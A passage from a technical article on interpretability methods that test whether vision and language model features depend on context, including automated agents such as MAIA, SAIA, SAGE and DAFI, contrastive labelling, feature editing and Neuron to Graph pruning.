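|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass near animals | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Grass | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass or animals | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Grass without animals | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −7 |

The interaction is zero for both "grass" and "animals", so it can't distinguish them, and a researcher needs all four activations to choose a label. An "Elsewhere" feature would look like the "animals" row, because it fires on any background if the animal is in the picture. The context dependence $C$ uses only the first two columns. It is 0.875 for "grass near animals" and 1 for "animals", so a high value shows that the surroundings matter but doesn't show whether the grass does.

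A large interaction doesn't require a special mechanism for combining the two. Let $g$ and $a$ be 1 when grass and animals are present and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(7g + 7a - 6)$$

gives exactly the four values in the first row, although the network only adds up evidence and applies a threshold. The label "grass near animals" is still right, because it describes when the neuron fires.

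Testing the word "near" requires another edit that moves the cows to the far side of the field. One scene is also too few, because unrelated details affect the activations. Suppose they shift each activation by about 2. The interaction combines four activations, so its typical error is about 4 for one scene and about 1 for the average of 16 scenes. Testing one guess about one feature on 16 scenes, with four images each, takes 64 images.

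### Agents that run their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates this kind of work. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, writes short programs that run experiments on a neuron. It usually begins with the 15 images that activate the neuron most, with everything outside the active region darkened. It then forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, and revises it based on the activations. One example in its instructions generates an image of a dog standing on grass, replaces the dog with a lion and compares the activations. Replacing the dog with a bush would be half of a two-by-two test.

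Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons with known rules to test whether MAIA's labels are correct. About 20 are conditional, including one that fires on grass only if the picture also contains a dog. Its activation map covers the grass but not the dog, so this neuron reproduces context loss almost exactly.

Human judges saw the true rule and two labels, and chose the label that matched the rule better. They preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to those of human experts with the same tools in 53%. These figures cover all the artificial neurons, most of which respond to a single concept. A label can win without naming the condition. For example, if the rule is grass with a dog, "grass" still beats "green texture". The result shows that experiments help, but it doesn't measure how often MAIA found the condition.

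For real neurons, the researchers generated images to fit each label. In a convolutional CLIP encoder, the neurons' average activation on these images was 3.41 for MAIA's labels, 2.79 for MILAN's and 3.29 for the experts'. The comparison images showed unrelated things such as a red bus, so this test would hardly penalise a label that leaves out context.

MAIA varied context systematically when its task called for it. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background. They asked MAIA to select neurons that recognised a breed regardless of background, without telling it which backgrounds went with which breeds. MAIA often tested all four breeds in several environments. It selected 22 of 50 neurons, and a classifier using only those was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed. The original network was 73.1% accurate,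 and a classifier using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method was 75.7% accurate. An agent may therefore be more likely to find that a feature needs a particular context if its instructions mention context.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA that must check its own conclusion. SAIA generates images of an object with the condition it has proposed and images of the same object without it. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round of experiments. The images without the condition are hard negatives, which MAIA's evaluation lacked.

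Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial object detectors with known dependencies, including a bird detector that responds fully only at the beach. Ten further detectors depended on two attributes. Five of these needed both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five, while a version of MAIA with the same tools never found both. With five detectors, the 95% range for SAIA's success rate is about 28% to 99%. For the other five detectors, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues think it stopped looking once it found one attribute.

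SAIA's results also suggest that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds. But SAIA uses a model's overall score for an image, not an activation map, so these results don't show whether an agent can overcome a misleading crop.

Agents can also label neurons too readily. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that MAIA and similar systems focus on strongly activating images and ignore the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. In a two-by-two test, such a neuron might give four similar activations or a different pattern in every scene.

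### Contrast images from the dataset

Bouanani and colleagues' contrastive labelling uses real contrast images instead of edited ones. This avoids editing faults, but the contrast image usually differs from the original in many ways. For example, a lawn without cows may be a suburban garden, with a fence and a house that the meadow didn't have.

The researchers tested five versions of label-selection methods, which chose from a fixed vocabulary with or without extra labels from a vision-language model. They then generated images of the chosen label and measured the neuron's activation. Adding labels written from strongly activating images alone raised that activation by about 8% on average, and adding labels written with contrast images raised it by about 10%. With contrast images, 529 of 600 labels were unique, compared with 390 without them.

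The rule for choosing contrast images can exclude the most useful ones, because it accepts only images on which the activation is below the neuron's average. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show grass with animals, 150 show only grass, 100 show only animals and 700 show neither. With the activations from the two-by-two test, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 8 + 150 \times 1 + 100 \times 1}{1{,}000} = 0.65.$$

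Empty lawns and animals on sand have an activation of 1, so none of them qualify as contrast images. Every contrast image then comes from the 700 that show neither grass nor an animal, and the comparison can't show that both are necessary. Accepting any image with less than half of the exemplar's activation would fix this. A feature that doesn't activate on near misses doesn't have this problem.

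The next step subtracts what the strong and contrast images share, which causes problems when they are very similar. One feature had strong images of elephants and contrast images of other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed so much of the animal content that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With half the subtraction, the label was "African elephant". In a set of skin photographs, the average similarity between strong and contrast images was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ times its original length, so small differences between the images can determine the label.

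### Changing the feature and redrawing the image

Gu and colleagues edit the feature inside the network instead of the input. Their method, RecSAEI, changes an SAE feature's activation on the patches where it fires, then uses a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. At patch $p$, the change is

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k,$$

where $h_p$ is the network's representation of the patch, $z_{p,k}$ is the feature's activation and $w_k$ is its direction. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes, and a larger $\gamma$ strengthens the feature. In one example, the top images suggested pale tail feathers but could also have meant a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which settled the matter.

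The redrawn image shows what the feature encodes but not what triggers it, because RecSAEI uses only the SAE weights that hold the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. A separate set of weights determines when the feature fires. If an SAE feature behaved like the grass neuron, strengthening it might produce thicker grass without showing that the feature needs animals in the image to fire. Even if a cow appeared, we would still have to remove a cow from a real photograph to learn whether the feature depends on it.

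Gu and colleagues found that individual patch features responded in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For features in language models, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described both the text that activates each feature and the words the feature makes more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute".

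In the two-image test, adding the redrawn images to the strong and weak examples raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for one encoder on bird photographs, but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Redrawn images are useful when one crop shows several properties, but they don't restore missing context.

### Changing a few words

Text is easier to edit cleanly than an image. Replacing "rowed" with "drove" in "She rowed back to the bank" leaves the other words unchanged. If the activation on "bank" falls from 8 to 1, the feature depends on the earlier word. These two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one relevant respect. Replacing "bank" with "shop" in both completes the two-by-two test.

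*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to write such tests for SAE features. The agent starts with four possible explanations based on ten top excerpts, writes new text for each, and accepts, rejects or refines the explanation according to the activation. One feature responds to "lock" in programs that coordinate several tasks, but stayed at its baseline level on "He turned the lock on the door." This tests context only loosely, because everything around the word changes. Another test corrected a local label that was too broad. Neuronpedia had labelled the feature as negative contractions, but it fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

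SAGE's labels were much better than Neuronpedia's for writing new text that activates the feature. Across 12 layers of three language models, the score on this task rose by between 0.11 and 0.55. The accuracy of predicting activations on other text rose by at most 0.18, and in one layer it didn't improve. Prediction accuracy is a fairer measure of understanding, because SAGE's agent works towards something close to the first score during its experiments. The comparison used only ten features per layer.

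Liu and colleagues score a label with two kinds of new text. Let $A$ be the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and $B$ the share of near misses that don't. The score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

Suppose a feature fires on "return" only in Go code. The label "the keyword return" is too broad. Its test set might contain two Go programs and eight in other languages, so $A = 0.2$. If the feature fires on none of the near misses, $B = 1$ and the score is 0.33. The label "'return nil' in Go code" is too narrow. Its near misses could all contain other uses of "return" in Go, which also make the feature fire, so $B = 0$ and the score is 0. Generated inputs can therefore reveal both kinds of error, provided that the near misses include the right cases.

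On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, the DAFI agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. A general coding agent scored 94.0% on 25 features but used about 17 times as much text per feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes another agent for Gemma-2-2B that proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses.

DAFI can also search for activating words without a large dataset, by inserting every word in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The …". This saves computation but removes nearly all context, so an induction feature that needs an earlier "chess board" would not activate. Starting from these short inputs gave a first score of 72.7%, compared with 82.1% from Neuronpedia's excerpts. The gap narrowed after refinement, during which the agent can change the template, with scores of 88.5% and 91.4%.

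### Pruning an excerpt to what the activation needs

An explainer that reads a fixed 32-token window may miss a clue further back. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, let each neuron's activation determine the length. They start with the token where a neuron fires most strongly in a 1,024-token text, then add earlier tokens one at a time until

$$\frac{f(\text{shortened text})}{f(\text{full text})} \ge 0.5.$$

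The method first finds a stretch of text that is enough to activate the neuron. To find which tokens in that stretch are needed, it replaces each one with a blank token and measures how much of the activation disappears, which is the context dependence $C$ for a single token. A second language model then suggests substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that still activate the neuron. The result is a graph of the tokens the neuron fires on and the earlier tokens they require. One graph shows a neuron that fires on "except" after words such as "everyone". Another neuron depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on "idae", an ending in scientific names such as "Gekkonidae", which can occur at varying distances.

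Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on all 18,432 neurons of a small six-layer model. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation passed half its maximum. They also compared the graphs with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Precision, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, first layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing token only | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Firing token and exactly the five before it | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
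| Graph | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

In the first row, a rule that looked only at the token was right about one time in five when it predicted that a last-layer neuron would fire. A label that names only the firing words would lead to much the same false predictions. The figures come from a small model and from texts that strongly activate each neuron, so they don't measure the share of context-dependent features in a modern language model.

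The graphs miss a good deal in later layers, partly because they match exact words. The cutoff of one half also hides weaker dependence on context. If a feature has an activation of 8 in the full text and 5 on the token alone, pruning stops immediately and shows no context, although $C$ is 0.375. If a feature tracks a whole passage, a few nearby clues may be enough to keep it active, and the pruned text then makes the feature look more specific than it is.

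Even so, pruning takes little compute. Processing the whole model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. Foote and colleagues also searched the graphs for tokens that appeared both as context and as the firing token, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences, a condition that would be easy to miss in an ordinary excerpt.

### Descriptions of neurons in the monkey brain

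In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) apply a full-image design to biological neurons. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a later one. For each neuron, they used a digital twin, a network trained to predict the neuron's recorded responses, to rank 1.2 million images by predicted response. A language model then read detailed captions of the 15 highest-ranked images and described what the images had in common. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it did the same for the 15 lowest-ranked images.

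To test a description, the researchers generated new images from it and adjusted their position, size and rotation to suit the neuron. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best image produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images with the same adjustments did this for 8.8%. The V1 results were similar, at 96.1% and 8.1%. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, but for only 56.6% in V1, where features such as exact orientation are hard to put into words.

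Because the captions cover the whole visible image, a description can include surroundings that a crop would remove. But the test shows only that the described content is enough to produce a high response. For example, one V4 neuron seems to respond most strongly to eye-like shapes, and its generated images place them in skin or other organic textures. A high response to these images doesn't show whether the texture matters. The test lacks images of the same shape on metal and of the texture without the shape, which are needed for comparison.

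Lad and colleagues tested the images on the twins, not the animals. They point out that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from similar pictures, which could make the descriptions look more successful than they are. The random images control for part of this but can't show whether the descriptions hold for very different kinds of pictures.

### What else an edit changes

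Replacing a cow in an image can also change its shadow, the texture of the grass and the sharpness of the whole picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's editor often failed at unusual changes, such as turning a person into a vase. They had MAIA request replacements because the editor handled removals less well. Using a better image generator improved MAIA's labels.

A sham edit can measure some of these side effects. Suppose the original activation is 8, replacing the cow with a hay bale lowers it to 1, and replacing it with another cow lowers it to 6. Up to 2 of the 7 points lost may come from the editing rather than the missing cow. The comparison is imperfect because a hay bale may be harder to draw convincingly than a second cow.

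Edited images can also be unlike anything in the training data. A cow on sand is unusual even if the edit is flawless, and adversarial edits to the inputs of prototype networks show that faint changes outside a region can alter its activation. The results can be checked against real photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows. These differ from the original images in more ways than the edited ones do, but they have no editing artifacts, so agreement between the two would be good evidence of which context the feature needs.

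### Thinking of the right context

An agent can't test a condition it hasn't considered. If it sees crops of grass and considers only the colour, length and species of the grass, it can run dozens of careful experiments without testing whether an animal matters. Li and colleagues found that SAIA did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. They attribute this to the expectations of the model behind the agent. MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case, an underwater image produced a higher activation than any exemplar, and MAIA wrote a label specific to that image without testing alternatives.

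Attribution maps and contrast images can suggest conditions to test, but changing one element at a time can still miss them. If a meadow contains two cows and either is enough to keep the activation at 8, removing just one has no effect, and the dependence appears only when both are gone. Testing every combination of ten elements would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ images per scene, so someone has to choose plausible combinations to test.

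Cost limits the choice further. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to run MAIA on 100 neurons of a convolutional network and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer, including repeat runs for neurons that got no label the first time. At those prices, a dictionary of 32,000 features would cost roughly $21,000 to $37,000. Labelling text features from short excerpts costs about $200 per million, so the agent is thousands of times more expensive per feature. Oikarinen and colleagues couldn't get the open models they tried to work as MAIA's backbone, but *AnyBottle* now has a shorter MAIA prompt for models that run locally, and has instructions for the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. For text, DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, or around 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,000. These prices are better suited to studying a few hundred important features than to labelling a whole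 dictionary.
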